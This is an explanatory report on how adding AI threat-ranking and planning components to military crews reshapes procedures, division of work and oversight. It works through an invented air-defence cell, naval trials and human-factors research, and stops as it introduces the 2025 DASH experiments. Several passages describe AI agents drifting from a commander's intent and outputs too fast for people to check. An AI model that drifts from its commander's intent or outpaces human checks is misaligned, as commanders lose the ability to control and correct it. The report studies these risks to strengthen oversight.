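# How adding an AI system to an integrated military system changes procedures, team communication and human-machine teamwork

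## Integrated military systems, their crews and the AI components added to them

Warships, air-defence batteries and command posts are integrated military systems, in which sensors, weapons, networks, software and people work as one unit. The people who operate such a system together, each in a set role, are its crew. Armed forces are adding AI components, meaning software that classifies, predicts, recommends, plans or acts as part of the system. The crew's procedures, communication and division of work developed around the older equipment, so a new component can disrupt all three even when it works as its makers intended.

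In May 2021 the British navy tried two AI programs, Startle and Sycoiea, in the operations rooms of the frigate HMS Lancaster and the destroyer HMS Dragon, during a NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland and Norway. According to the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021), Startle gives alerts and recommendations to the sailors who monitor the "air picture", the display of everything flying nearby. Sycoiea evaluates the threats and advises on the best weapon for each. According to a UK government press release, the developers made both programs work alongside the ships' existing radar and combat management systems.

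According to the navy's article, Sycoiea is faster than the most experienced operator, but the article gives no timings and no comparison with a crew working without the software. Its most useful evidence is a remark by Leading Seaman Sean Brooks of HMS Lancaster, who said he had identified missile threats faster than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". He meant this as praise, but it also means that one sailor knows of a missile before his colleagues do. Somebody then has to decide whom he tells, whether he checks the alert first, and whether the commander acts on his word or waits for the usual reports.

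Without ranking software, the crew in an operations room decides which object to deal with first by looking and talking. One person reports an object, another says what it probably is, and a third says whether a weapon can reach it. A ranked list on the screen can reverse this sequence, so that crew members see the ranking first, then look at the object at the top, and speak mainly when they disagree.

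### Why one change reaches the whole crew

Shephard Media's *Battle management C2 systems are driving the next phase* describes integrated air defence as sensors and weapons from several companies under a single control structure. Its main example is IBCS, a command system that Northrop Grumman makes for the US Army. The US Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* gives an example in which a friendly aircraft detects an enemy missile site and passes the data into the network. Another unit, which need not have detected the site with its own sensors, then destroys it before it fires. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the US Army's new command platform joins more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface.

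Errors can also spread through these connections. In a July 2026 opinion article in CIMSEC's *Future Tech*, John Babick points out that a destroyer's combat systems fuse inputs from several sensors, each with its own refresh rate and ways of failing, while the sailors on watch may work six hours on and six hours off for weeks. An AI component that ranks threats relies on the fused data. If one radar supplies an old position, the ranking may be wrong, and the person who acts on it may be at a desk with no radar display.

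People in a crew depend on one another in much the same way. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a US scientific advisory committee, adopts a definition of a team as two or more interdependent individuals with common goals and assigned roles. People who report to an officer and receive orders separately are not a team under this definition. The chapter also states that a team's performance is not the sum of individual performances. Software that doubles the rate at which a radar operator reports objects does little for the crew if the colleague who identifies them was already the bottleneck. It may even worsen the crew's performance, because the queue of unidentified objects grows.

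A procedure is the agreed order of steps for a task, including who does each step, who checks it and who may approve it. Much of what makes it work is unwritten, including the crew's non-technical skills. The University of Aberdeen defines these as the social, cognitive and personal management skills needed for safe and effective performance. They include communication, leadership, teamwork, decision-making, handling stress and fatigue, and situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, when a radar operator sees a fast object, a colleague who knows that a friendly jet is due back on that heading can tell the operator what it probably is.

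A human-machine team consists of people and at least one machine that pursue the same goal, affect the same situation and coordinate their actions. The National Academies committee would not count a soldier's gun, helmet or map as part of the team, because they have no interdependent role in the work. Researchers still disagree about whether AI is better called a teammate or a tool.

### An invented air-defence cell

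An invented cell with an invented procedure and software illustrates these dependencies. Its five members are a commander, an identification officer, a weapons controller, a radar operator and a data-link operator. The data link is the network neighbouring units use to share their tracks. A track is the running record of one detected object.

Before the AI arrives, the cell handles a new track like this:

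1. The radar operator calls out the track, with its direction, height and speed.
2. The data-link operator checks whether a neighbouring unit already holds the same object, and tells the room what that unit knows.
3. The identification officer compares the track with transponder replies, flight plans and known air corridors, then declares it friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown and gives a reason.
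4. The weapons controller says which launcher can reach it and how long the chance will last.
5. The commander decides which track comes first and approves or refuses an engagement.
6. The weapons controller reads the order back and carries it out.

Suppose two unknown tracks appear, one fast and one slow. The radar operator reports the fast one first, and everybody treats it as the danger. Then the data-link operator reports that a neighbouring battery watched the slow one take off from an enemy airfield, and the identification officer finds a flight plan that fits the fast one. The commander now puts the slow track first. All five crew members have heard the reasons, and any of them could have objected during the discussion.

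The commander decides the ranking at step five, but the four earlier steps build it and continuously check it. The method is slow because only one person can usefully speak at a time, and with twenty tracks in the air the crew cannot talk fast enough to keep up. This is a good reason to want help from software.

The cell now receives a threat-ranking AI. It combines the radar tracks, data-link tracks and declared identities, and displays a scored list of tracks on all five screens, with the most dangerous at the top. It cannot fire anything, and the commander still approves every engagement. The change adds only one box to the equipment diagram, but the six steps do not cover the list. Nobody is assigned to check it, and the crew has not agreed how to tell the room that it is wrong.

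### What the AI component hands to the crew

AI components can be sorted into four types by what the crew receives from them. For understanding the crew's daily work, this is more useful than grading AI by its level of autonomy, as engineers often do.

| The crew receives | In the invented cell | What is left for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| A label | "Track 12: probably a cruise missile" | Check the label, judge how much it matters, decide |
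| A ranking | Track 12 is first of nine | Check the order, including what is far down the list, then decide |
| A plan | Engage track 12 from the north launcher, then track 7 from the south | Understand the plan, look for what it leaves out, approve, change or reject it |
| An action already taken | The launcher has fired at track 12 | Notice, stop any further action if possible, deal with the result |

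Products move from one row to another as their makers extend them. Rozouvan (2026), in *IAV 2026*, reports that the defence company Thales is developing threat prioritisation for DigitalCrew, a software package for armoured vehicles whose interface already shows target classifications. This addition would move DigitalCrew from labelling targets to ranking them. Sycoiea belongs in two rows because advice on which weapon to use is already a small plan.

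At headquarters, the main prospective use of AI is planning. In a concept paper with no experiment behind it, Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, discuss software that could quickly generate many courses of action, the worked-out options from which a commander chooses. They note that commanders rely heavily on their staff for analysis and recommendations, and they expect AI to change the practices commanders now use to keep control. One such practice is the confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent to expose misunderstandings before anyone moves. Officers who built a plan themselves know the reasons for it, but those who receive one from software can restate it perfectly without knowing, for example, why it avoids a particular road.

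The US Army's account of IBCS illustrates the last row. It describes targeting data being passed on "for automated engagement or rapid-human decision". The passage is about automation in general, but an AI component that could start an engagement would leave the crew in the same position. They would either decide whether to engage or find out that the system had already engaged.

These distinctions depend on the workflow and the time available as well as on the software. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes a US solicitation for software that turns sensor data into alerts with confidence scores. The alerts are meant to support workflows that include an analyst, workflows that a human supervises, and fully automated workflows. The same alert is therefore a label when an analyst has to check it and a trigger when another machine acts on it.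 A ranking is advice if the commander of the invented cell has two minutes, but it comes close to being an order if only eight seconds are left, because hardly anyone will work through the other eight tracks in that time.

### People and technology as one system

The idea that equipment and working practices form a single system is older than computers in most workplaces. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London developed it around 1950 from studies of British coal mines, where managers had brought in new machinery without analysing how working practices would have to change. Davis, Challenger and colleagues (2014), in *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking*, draw such a system as a hexagon with every corner joined to every other. They extended a four-part scheme that the management scholar Harold Leavitt published in 1965. Leeds University Business School's *Socio-technical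 systems theory* uses the same six corners. Filled in for the invented cell, they are:

- Goals: stop attacks without shooting at friendly or civilian aircraft. If headquarters starts to measure how fast the cell responds, because the AI makes speed possible, the balance between those two aims may shift.
- People: five specialists, whose skills and staffing levels fit the old way of working.
- Procedures: the six steps, the read-back, the rule that only the commander approves an engagement.
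- Technology: radar, data link, launchers, displays, and now the ranking software.
- Infrastructure: the room, the power supply, the network, and a seating plan that lets everyone hear everyone else.
- Culture: what people take for granted, such as whether a junior radar operator may contradict the commander, or whether doubting the computer looks like caution or like obstruction.

Only the fourth item appears on the purchase order. The joined corners are a reminder to ask what it does to the other five.

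Davis, Challenger and colleagues apply the hexagon to the 1989 disaster at the Hillsborough football stadium in England. An analysis of the technology alone might have stopped at the radios that failed that day. The hexagon also brings in a preoccupation with hooliganism (culture), which put security ahead of safety (goals), along with poor coordination between agencies, too little expert input and an outdated stadium. This analysis was made in hindsight, and the method is better at making sure analysts consider all six factors than at predicting how large an effect will be. The paper therefore calls for more predictive work.

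*Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges* (Davis, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of Quenda-bot, a construction robot that drives long screws into timber boards. Its engineers began with the technical side. The robot could read the building's digital plans but could not find its way around a dangerous site unsupervised, so it would succeed only as part of a team with people. Specialists in work design joined the project, and the resulting human-robot team installed 300-millimetre screws faster and more accurately than experienced workers. However, the project team consulted industry members but no construction workers, who knew the site best.

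Armed forces address this problem through an engineering practice called human systems integration (human factors integration in Britain), which means designing and testing people, procedures and equipment together. The British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024) makes it mandatory in all defence acquisition projects. It divides the subject into five areas (personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and health hazards, and organisational and social matters) and states that a decision in one can easily affect another. For example, more automation may change how many people a unit needs. It also says that many projects do not consider the user as part of the system at all.

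Testing often has the same gap. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that it has concentrated on the technical product's performance and reliability and neglected how the product fits in with its operators. The solicitation that Peck describes, for example, asks for results on the display within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two, and for better speed and accuracy than existing systems. These are sensible demands, but the time limit covers only the period before the crew starts working with the result.

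Software that performs well in a laboratory can still fail at work, as a medical case shows. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recounts a 2020 study of software that detects diabetic eye disease. The software was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of problems involving the setting and the people in it, which came to light only in the field. Clinics differ from operations rooms, and a single case cannot show how often such failures occur.

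Suppose a laboratory runs the invented cell's AI on recorded attacks, and the AI ranks the most dangerous track first 95 times in 100. That result is useful, but it does not show whether the crew would notice the mistake in the other five cases. That depends on crew behaviour the recordings do not contain: whether the data-link operator still mentions what the neighbouring battery saw, whether the identification officer still gives reasons aloud, and whether the commander still listens with the list already in view.

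## Which tasks the AI takes over and which new tasks it creates

In the invented cell, nobody is assigned to notice when the AI has ranked a track wrongly. Assigning that task is part of function allocation, which means deciding which tasks the people do, which the machine does and which they share. Adding an AI component creates new tasks as well as redistributing existing ones, and a crew that has not planned for the new tasks will do them badly or not at all.

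### Dividing the work

The analysis starts by listing functions and sorting them into the four kinds that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each kind can have its own level of automation (*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, 2026). In the cell, radar detection is acquisition; identification and ranking are analysis; the choice of target is a decision; and the launch is an action.

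Most of the tasks on this list come from the cell's six written steps, but some do not. *The machine as a partner*, a paper on AI assistants for fighter pilots, distinguishes the task, which is what the rules prescribe, from the activity, which is what people actually do. An analyst who works only from the manual will miss the cell's unwritten habits, so nobody will decide who should keep them up once the cell starts using the AI.

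Designers next work out who can do each function. They used to compare the general strengths of people and machines, but current AI fits such comparisons poorly. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites test results in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Designers therefore have to test the AI on the particular function, with the data it will receive in use. People and machines can also share a function. CNA's *Addressing AI’s Operational Challenges*, a 2021 paper from a research organisation that serves the US Navy, describes newer methods in which designers consider whether a person could lead a task with the machine's support, or the reverse.

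Each function then needs a level of autonomy for each mode of operation, such as a quiet watch, a mass attack or a failed data link. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a widely used ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 a person has a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or informing anyone. The cell might run its ranking at level 4 on a quiet watch. In a mass attack it might move to level 5, with the AI preselecting the next track for the commander's approval. If the data link failed, the crew might drop to level 1.

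*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) similarly varies the AI's autonomy by type of work, in this case for the Brazilian armed forces. The AI agent could combine logistics and maintenance data fairly freely. At theatre level it could propose courses of action for a commander to approve, and at the tactical level it could issue only alerts and suggestions. Reducing autonomy as the work gets closer to the weapons seems sensible, but the proposal does not account for time pressure.

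Someone must also have the authority to change the level of automation. In adaptable automation, a person changes it. In adaptive automation, the software changes it, for example when it detects that an operator is overloaded. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) cites a summary of experiments in which people tended to prefer adaptable automation. This preference doesn't prove that it produces better results, but commanders have a practical reason to prefer it during an air attack, because if they didn't change the level themselves, they have to find out that it changed.

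Finally, the designers name the person who stays accountable. Nichols observes that a human subordinate becomes answerable when ordered into a position, but an AI agent does not, so commanders must own every authority and risk. The designers must still decide which person answers for what. In the cell, the commander answers for each engagement and the identification officer for each declared identity. Someone must also answer for the ranking, and that person needs time to review it, access to the data behind the scores and permission to overrule it. Otherwise, they would be blamed for a ranking they could not check or change.

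One possible allocation for the cell looks like this:

| Function | Before the AI | With the AI | Work the AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a new track | Radar operator | Radar operator; the AI reads the same data | Warn the room when the data look wrong |
| Find out what neighbours know | Data-link operator | The AI takes in neighbours' tracks; the operator still asks questions | Report what the data feed leaves out |
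| Identify the track | Identification officer | Identification officer | Correct errors quickly, because each one shifts the ranking |
| Rank the tracks | All five by talking; the commander decides | The AI proposes, the identification officer checks, the commander decides | Check the whole list and announce mistakes |
| Choose a launcher | Weapons controller | Weapons controller | Say when the top track is out of reach |
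| Approve an engagement | Commander | Commander | Give a reason for departing from the ranking |

The AI takes the lead in only one of the six rows but adds work in all of them. The identification officer gets the most new work, with no reduction in existing duties. It may be better to give the checking to the data-link operator, who now makes fewer routine reports, if that person is trained to judge threats.

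### The work that comes with the AI

In the cell, someone has to set up the AI before the first aircraft appears, entering the sites to defend, the open air corridors and perhaps how heavily the score should weigh speed against heading. Whoever does this decides part of the ranking in advance. The effect is larger with AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own tools and sources. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that an agent's choice of sources determines what information a commander can reason with. Part of the decision then moves to the software, often without anyone agreeing to it. They develop such points through five invented command scenarios, so these are reasoned predictions rather than measurements.

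The second task is monitoring the AI, which takes more work as the software produces more output. In one of the scenarios, an agent proposes new assignments whenever a unit's status changes. Officers therefore receive the most proposals when unit statuses are changing quickly, which is also when they have the least time to review each one.

Checking an AI system's output can be harder than it looks, because parts that are each sound may not work together. Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent that hands supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subordinate agents. Each returns a valid plan, but the three plans may assume different force positions and timetables. Human planners could have discovered the conflict while talking to one another. When software does the coordinating, someone has to check the plans against each other.

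The commander also has to settle disagreements between officers and the AI. When the identification officer doubted the radar operator, they could ask each other for reasons, but the AI may give only a score without reasons. The commander then has to choose between an officer's explanation and a number that may rest on data the officer has not seen. People outside the room, such as those at a neighbouring battery or a headquarters, may also want to know why the cell is acting on the AI's advice. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people complied twice as often when they could see why software wanted to re-route a drone. Higher compliance does not necessarily mean better judgement, though, because a plausible reason for a bad route might increase compliance just as much.

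Maintenance includes sorting the information an AI agent has stored, as well as repairs. In the naval scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent keeps its picture of the situation at sea from one watch to the next, but that picture mixes sensor observations with the agent's own inferences. The officer who takes over has to separate the two or accept both.

Designers are unlikely to foresee all these tasks before people try the system. The PRODEC method, described in *The machine as a partner*, therefore puts people and prototype software through simulated missions to find functions that emerge during use. Its main trial, the MOHICAN project, paired fighter pilots with virtual assistants. The emergent functions helped the team redesign both the assistant and the pilots' training. The paper is mostly about method, so it is better evidence that such functions appear than of how much work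 they cause.

### Does automation leave people the hardest work?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation has built-in ironies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises her argument: automating a process leaves people with the hardest tasks, erodes the skills those tasks require, and gives people monitoring work that they cannot keep doing well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to current AI agents: human oversight matters most in rare events, which automation leaves people least prepared for.

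The claim about monitoring is well supported. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but also reduces situation awareness and makes recovery worse when the automation fails. Most of this research predates today's AI, but it still applies because the weakness is in human attention, which has not changed.

The claim about the hardest tasks is less certain, because it assumes that machines take the easy ones. The test results Nichols cites do not follow that order. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites work by Autor and Thompson, who found that automation can raise or lower the expertise a job demands, depending on whether it removes the least or the most expert tasks. A crew may be left with both hard cases and easy-looking ones that the AI gets wrong for no obvious reason. This may be harder to manage than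 the situation Bainbridge described, because the crew cannot save its attention for the difficult cases.

### An experiment with four levels of autonomy

Rebensky and colleagues tested how people divide the work with AI teammates at different levels. One person supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible convoy routes. Every photograph needed a label (friendly, enemy or neutral), and at the end the person chose the route that was free of enemies. The four conditions differed in who did the labelling:

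- Manual (level 1): the drones found targets, and the person labelled them.
- Advice (level 4): a message suggested a label, and the person selected one.
- Consent (level 5): the software had already selected a label, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- Veto (level 7): the software labelled and confirmed the target, and the person could change the label afterwards.

Forty-nine people completed the study. The researchers excluded two for limited English and six as outliers on trust, leaving 41 with an average age of 24. More than half had never operated a drone. The study used a within-subjects design, so everyone completed a five-minute mission in each of the four conditions, in varying order. The drones missed two targets per mission and, wherever the software suggested or chose labels, got two labels wrong, so they were about 92 per cent reliable at both finding and labelling targets.

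| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People choosing a wrong route (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants were more accurate and had less workload and stress in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. These differences were statistically significant, but those between consent and veto and between manual and advice were not. The comparison between advice and consent is the most instructive because in both conditions the software was equally accurate and the person had the final say. The main difference was that in the consent condition a menu already showed the software's answer. One participant said the advice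 condition "still feels like manual".

The averages do not show that more participants left wrong labels uncorrected as autonomy rose, especially under veto. Participants also found fewer of the missed targets under veto than under manual control. The paper recommends consent and says it led to the best error correction, but its own results on wrong labels favour advice. The route choices also slightly favour advice, but counts of zero to four are too small to rely on.

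Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. Participants took the most extra photographs of their own in the advice condition. The researchers treated this as a sign of distrust, though spare time may partly explain it. Average answers to a single question about coordination ranged from 3.21 to 3.38 on a four-point scale, and 10 to 20 per cent of answers were missing in each condition. Perhaps participants could not rate coordination because they did not feel any was taking place.

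The cell can take little from the experiment beyond a warning about small details of the display. The experiment involved no crew, so no colleague could catch a mistake, and five minutes is too short to show how attention fades during a watch. The "veto" also came after the event, when a person can still correct a label but cannot recall most missiles.

### Approving, supervising and letting go

Armed forces are now choosing between requiring human consent for an AI's actions and allowing looser control. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that soldiers at the command watch AI agents do routine tasks, and that a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. In October the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all work still had a human in the loop. He also said that an agent could finish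 in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If both figures are right, an officer working at the old pace cannot check all the output as fast as the agent produces it, so the command must either check samples or find a faster way to check.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

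In a draft defence bill completed in June, a US Senate committee tried to define what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. These requirements are useful alongside a function list, but none of them guarantees operators enough time.

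Requiring operators to approve every recommendation does not solve this either. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when software improves and when approving becomes a habit. Either could produce a 99 per cent approval rate. They suggest recording when operators reject a recommendation, and why.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes that commanders should not have to intervene continuously. They set the intent, the roles and the limits, and AI-enabled systems handle parts of the execution. Armed forces already delegate to people this way. But as one scenario from Richard and colleagues shows, an agent may change its priorities because the situation has changed or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the two look the same from outside. A commander can question a human subordinate who does this, and will need some equivalent for the agent.

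### Teammate or tool

Nichols wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, a view he formed partly by running a set of them in his basement as a hobby. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute over how people should view computers back to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart saw it as a means of extending human abilities. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now defends Engelbart's side and prefers the word "supertool" to "teammate".

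Lyons and colleagues make a good case for the teammate view. A pilot readily trusts an autopilot but would hesitate to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The autopilot does one predictable thing that the pilot can verify, but the pilot needs to know the drone's goal and whether it assesses the threat the same way. Human teams handle such uncertainty by sharing goals and volunteering information. Lyons and colleagues argue that designers should build the same behaviour into machines whose work is that closely tied to a person's.

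Supporters of the tool view can reply that a machine cannot answer for its actions, and that calling it a teammate obscures who is responsible. The word may also mislead the crew, since a study cited in *Team Training in the Age of AI* (Asiala and McCarthy, 2025) found that people often expect flawless performance and seamless communication from AI teammates. Shneiderman argues that people can keep a high level of control even over highly automated systems.

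Experiments have not settled which tasks an AI takes over and which it creates, partly because many of them study an AI that works much like a tool. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 papers containing 54 studies of human-AI teams. The AI advised people in 32 studies and managed them in two. In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI assisted one person, usually by making a recommendation that the person could accept or reject. The review questions whether findings from one type of team apply to another, and a crew of five differs greatly from one person working with one AI.

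Whether the AI is treated as a tool or a teammate affects its design. A tool should have visible settings, behave predictably and be easy to override. A teammate should also announce what it is doing and offer information unasked. Asiala and McCarthy mention a third model, the dog and its handler, in which a person supervises a partner with very different abilities. For the cell's AI, it seems better to decide on each behaviour separately than to argue over the label. The AI should warn the crew unprompted when it loses a data source, as a teammate would, but it does not need any authority over the engagement.

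### Ranks and crew size

New divisions of work eventually affect the rank structure. In 2021, CNA raised possible effects as questions for the US Navy and Marine Corps to study. Planning software might free staff officers from working out details, giving them more time for the overall design of an operation. Junior personnel might increasingly take direction from machines instead of officers. Something similar could happen in the cell without any formal change. A radar operator who always looks first at the track the AI ranks highest is already taking direction from it, even though the commander has not ordered this.

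The division of work between officers and enlisted personnel may also change. Officers have developed most new air combat tactics, because the aircraft needed to test them are expensive to operate. CNA suggests that enlisted sailors and marines could do this work in a virtual environment. The navy has already created a group of warrant officers, who rank between enlisted personnel and commissioned officers, to operate its first carrier-based unmanned tanker. Such changes are hard to fit into a personnel system with separate career paths and a fixed pyramid of ranks.

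An AI system can shrink the crew on a ship or at a battery while the total number of people needed stays the same or grows. According to CNA, unmanned aircraft did not reduce the human work the US Air Force needed for the related missions. They removed the pilot from the aircraft but created more work in maintenance, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

In the invented cell, the data-link operator would be the person most likely to be removed, since the AI now takes in the neighbours' tracks by itself. But this operator learned that the slow aircraft had taken off from an enemy airfield. If the data feed has no field for the airfield of origin, a cell of four will see the neighbour's track on its screens, but nobody will have the job of asking about it.

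## How operating procedures change

If the cell loses its data-link operator, someone has to delete step two of its procedure or give the step to a colleague. Even if the operator stays, someone has to write down when to speak and who waits for the answer. The equipment does not determine these choices. In a study for NASA, *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, Degani and Wiener (1994) found that two airlines flying the same type of Boeing had quite different checklists because each company had its own idea of how its crews should work.

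### The parts of a procedure

According to Degani and Wiener, a procedure should specify six things unambiguously: the task, when to do it, who does it, the actions involved, their order, and the feedback that shows the task is complete. A cell that can fire missiles also needs rules on who approves, how long the crew has, what the crew records and when it stops. Adding the ranking AI affects all of these.

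| Part | In the cell's six steps | With the ranking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new track appears | The list can also change order when no new track has appeared, and no step covers that |
| Order of steps | Report, identify, then rank | A ranking is on the screen before anyone has spoken |
| Owner | One person for each step | Nobody owns the list |
| Cross-check | People with different information hear each other's reasons | Five people read the same list |
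| Approval | The commander decides after hearing four reports | The commander can decide after reading one line |
| Time limit | The weapons controller says how long the chance will last | Ranking takes less time, but checking the list takes more |
| Record | The spoken reports and the order | The list keeps changing, so the log needs the version the commander saw |
| Stop rule | The commander refuses an engagement | The crew also needs a rule for when to stop using the list |

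The damage to the cross-check is the hardest to see, because the procedure still names two people. Suppose the radar operator and the identification officer each overlook one dangerous track in ten, for unrelated reasons. They will both overlook the same track about one time in a hundred. If they both rely on the list instead, and it is wrong one time in ten, they will both be wrong one time in ten, so the second person adds very little.

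Degani and Wiener cite an analysis of 93 accidents that destroyed airliners between 1977 and 1984. The most common crew error was departing from basic procedure, which was a factor in 33 per cent of the accidents. The next most common was an inadequate check by the second crew member, at 26 per cent.

Procedures also need careful time limits, because a step can be correct and still come at a bad moment. In 1990 a MarkAir Boeing 737 crashed about 7.5 miles short of a runway in Alaska after the captain descended too early. US accident investigators thought the first officer had probably missed the error because he was busy with other duties, including resetting air-supply switches for a gravel runway. The manufacturer recommended doing this below 10,000 feet and the airline's written procedure called for it below 5,000, so the captain complied with both when he gave the instruction at about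 1,700 feet. An instruction to "check the list" with no time limit has the same flaw, since the cell might have to do it when a missile is twenty seconds away.

### Why the written steps and actual practice drift apart

Degani and Wiener interviewed managers and pilots at three US airlines and watched crews from a spare cockpit seat on more than 200 flights. They describe four levels, each of which should follow from the one above:

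- Philosophy is management's broad view of how to operate, for example that automation is just another tool to help the pilot.
- Policy turns this into general rules, such as leaving the use of automatic features to the crew.
- Procedure gives the steps. On an instrument approach, the crew first chooses a level of automation, then sets up the cockpit to match.
- Practice is what the crew actually does.

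They measure trouble by the gap between procedure and practice, which grows as departures from procedure become larger or more frequent. They acknowledge that they have not proved their model, which rests on interviews, observation and incident reports rather than an experiment. The model is useful here because it explains why new equipment widens the gap.

One reason is that an old step can take on a new effect. In traditional cockpits, the pilot who was not flying dialled each newly assigned altitude into an alerting device. With the autopilot on, that altitude also limits where the aircraft goes, because the autopilot will not cross it. The old step therefore gave the pilot who was not flying some control of the flight path, which that pilot was not supposed to have. Several airlines moved the step to the pilot flying. The identification officer's declaration in the cell changes in a similar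 way. It was an opinion that four colleagues could weigh, and now it also reorders the list.

The upper levels can change without crews being told. One airline at first flew its automated aircraft as much as possible like an older Boeing 727. New managers then wanted maximum use of automation, and the airline later settled on a middle position without formally telling all its crews. Some check pilots kept grading by the previous standard, which crews summed up as "we bought it, you use it", so crews flew differently when an examiner was aboard. An inspection of the cell could go wrong in the same way if people check the list only while the inspector is present.

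One airline tried stricter procedures for descents in its automated 737s, but pilots ignored them and the company quietly abandoned the project. Degani and Wiener argue that many tasks involving automation are too complex and interactive for a rigid script, since the software offers several ways to reach the same result and the best one depends on the conditions. This probably applies even more to AI whose output varies with the situation. It makes more sense for the cell's procedure to require somebody to compare the list with the spoken reports than to prescribe which columns to open.

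Old habits also survive a change of procedure. In a report to NASA's incident-reporting system, a pilot who had flown with 20 to 30 first officers under a new checklist estimated that crews did all of it correctly about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The pilot added that, under pressure, everyone sometimes went back to calls from the previous checklist. This is one annoyed pilot's estimate, but it suggests that during a mass attack the cell's radar operator might call out tracks in the old way while the commander reads the new list.

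Departures from procedure are not always harmful. One captain used to enter each new altitude first and then read back to air traffic control the number on the display, not the one in his memory. No rule required this, but it could catch a slip between hearing and typing. Degani and Wiener recommend a formal channel for crews to report problems and make suggestions without punishment, with management required to reply. They also want designers to reassess all procedures and policies when new technology arrives, which is much more work than adding a page about the new device. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Air Force's plans for AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

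### The cell's procedure, rewritten

A rewritten procedure for the cell might start when a new track appears or when a different track moves into the top three.

1. The radar operator calls out the track's direction, height and speed.
2. The data-link operator tells the room what neighbouring units know, including anything the data feed leaves out.
3. The identification officer declares an identity, gives a reason and enters it. The AI updates the list.
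4. The data-link operator compares the list with what the room has just heard, and calls "list agrees" or "list disputed", with a track number and a reason.
5. The weapons controller says which launcher can reach the most urgent tracks and how long the chance will last.
6. The commander names the track to deal with first and approves or refuses an engagement, giving a reason if that track is not at the top of the list.
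7. The weapons controller reads the order back and carries it out. The software saves the list as it stood at that moment.

The data-link operator has ten seconds for step four. If no call comes within that time, the commander treats the list as disputed and bases the decision on the spoken reports. After two disputed lists in five minutes, or a warning that the AI has lost a data source, the crew switches the list off and returns to the six old steps, so it must keep practising them.

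Suppose the fast and slow tracks from the earlier example appear again, and the AI ranks the fast one first. The fast track drops down the list once the identification officer enters its flight plan. But the feed has no field to show that the slow track came from an enemy airfield, so that track stays sixth. The data-link operator disputes the list, and the commander moves the slow track to first. The log now contains a reason that the software's developers can use.

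The limited trigger is a compromise. A ten-second check for each of twenty tracks would take 200 seconds and fill the room with talk. Degani and Wiener describe an airline whose pilots had to call out so many numbers on final approach that one of them never stopped talking, and they warn that so many callouts can hide the important number. But a check limited to changes in the top three can miss a dangerous track that the AI wrongly ranks ninth, so the data-link operator also needs to read the lower part of the list at set intervals, perhaps every two minutes.

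The procedure adds one step. After fifty lists without a mistake, however, the operator may start saying "list agrees" without looking, an example of automation bias. Another version would hide the list until step three is complete, so that the crew forms its own view first. That would be slower, and only a trial could show whether the better judgement was worth the delay.

### The DASH experiments of 2025

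The best-documented recent trials of AI in this kind of work are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The three rounds in 2025 each covered a different decision. In each round, programmers had about two weeks in Las Vegas to build planning software alongside air battle managers, the specialists who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

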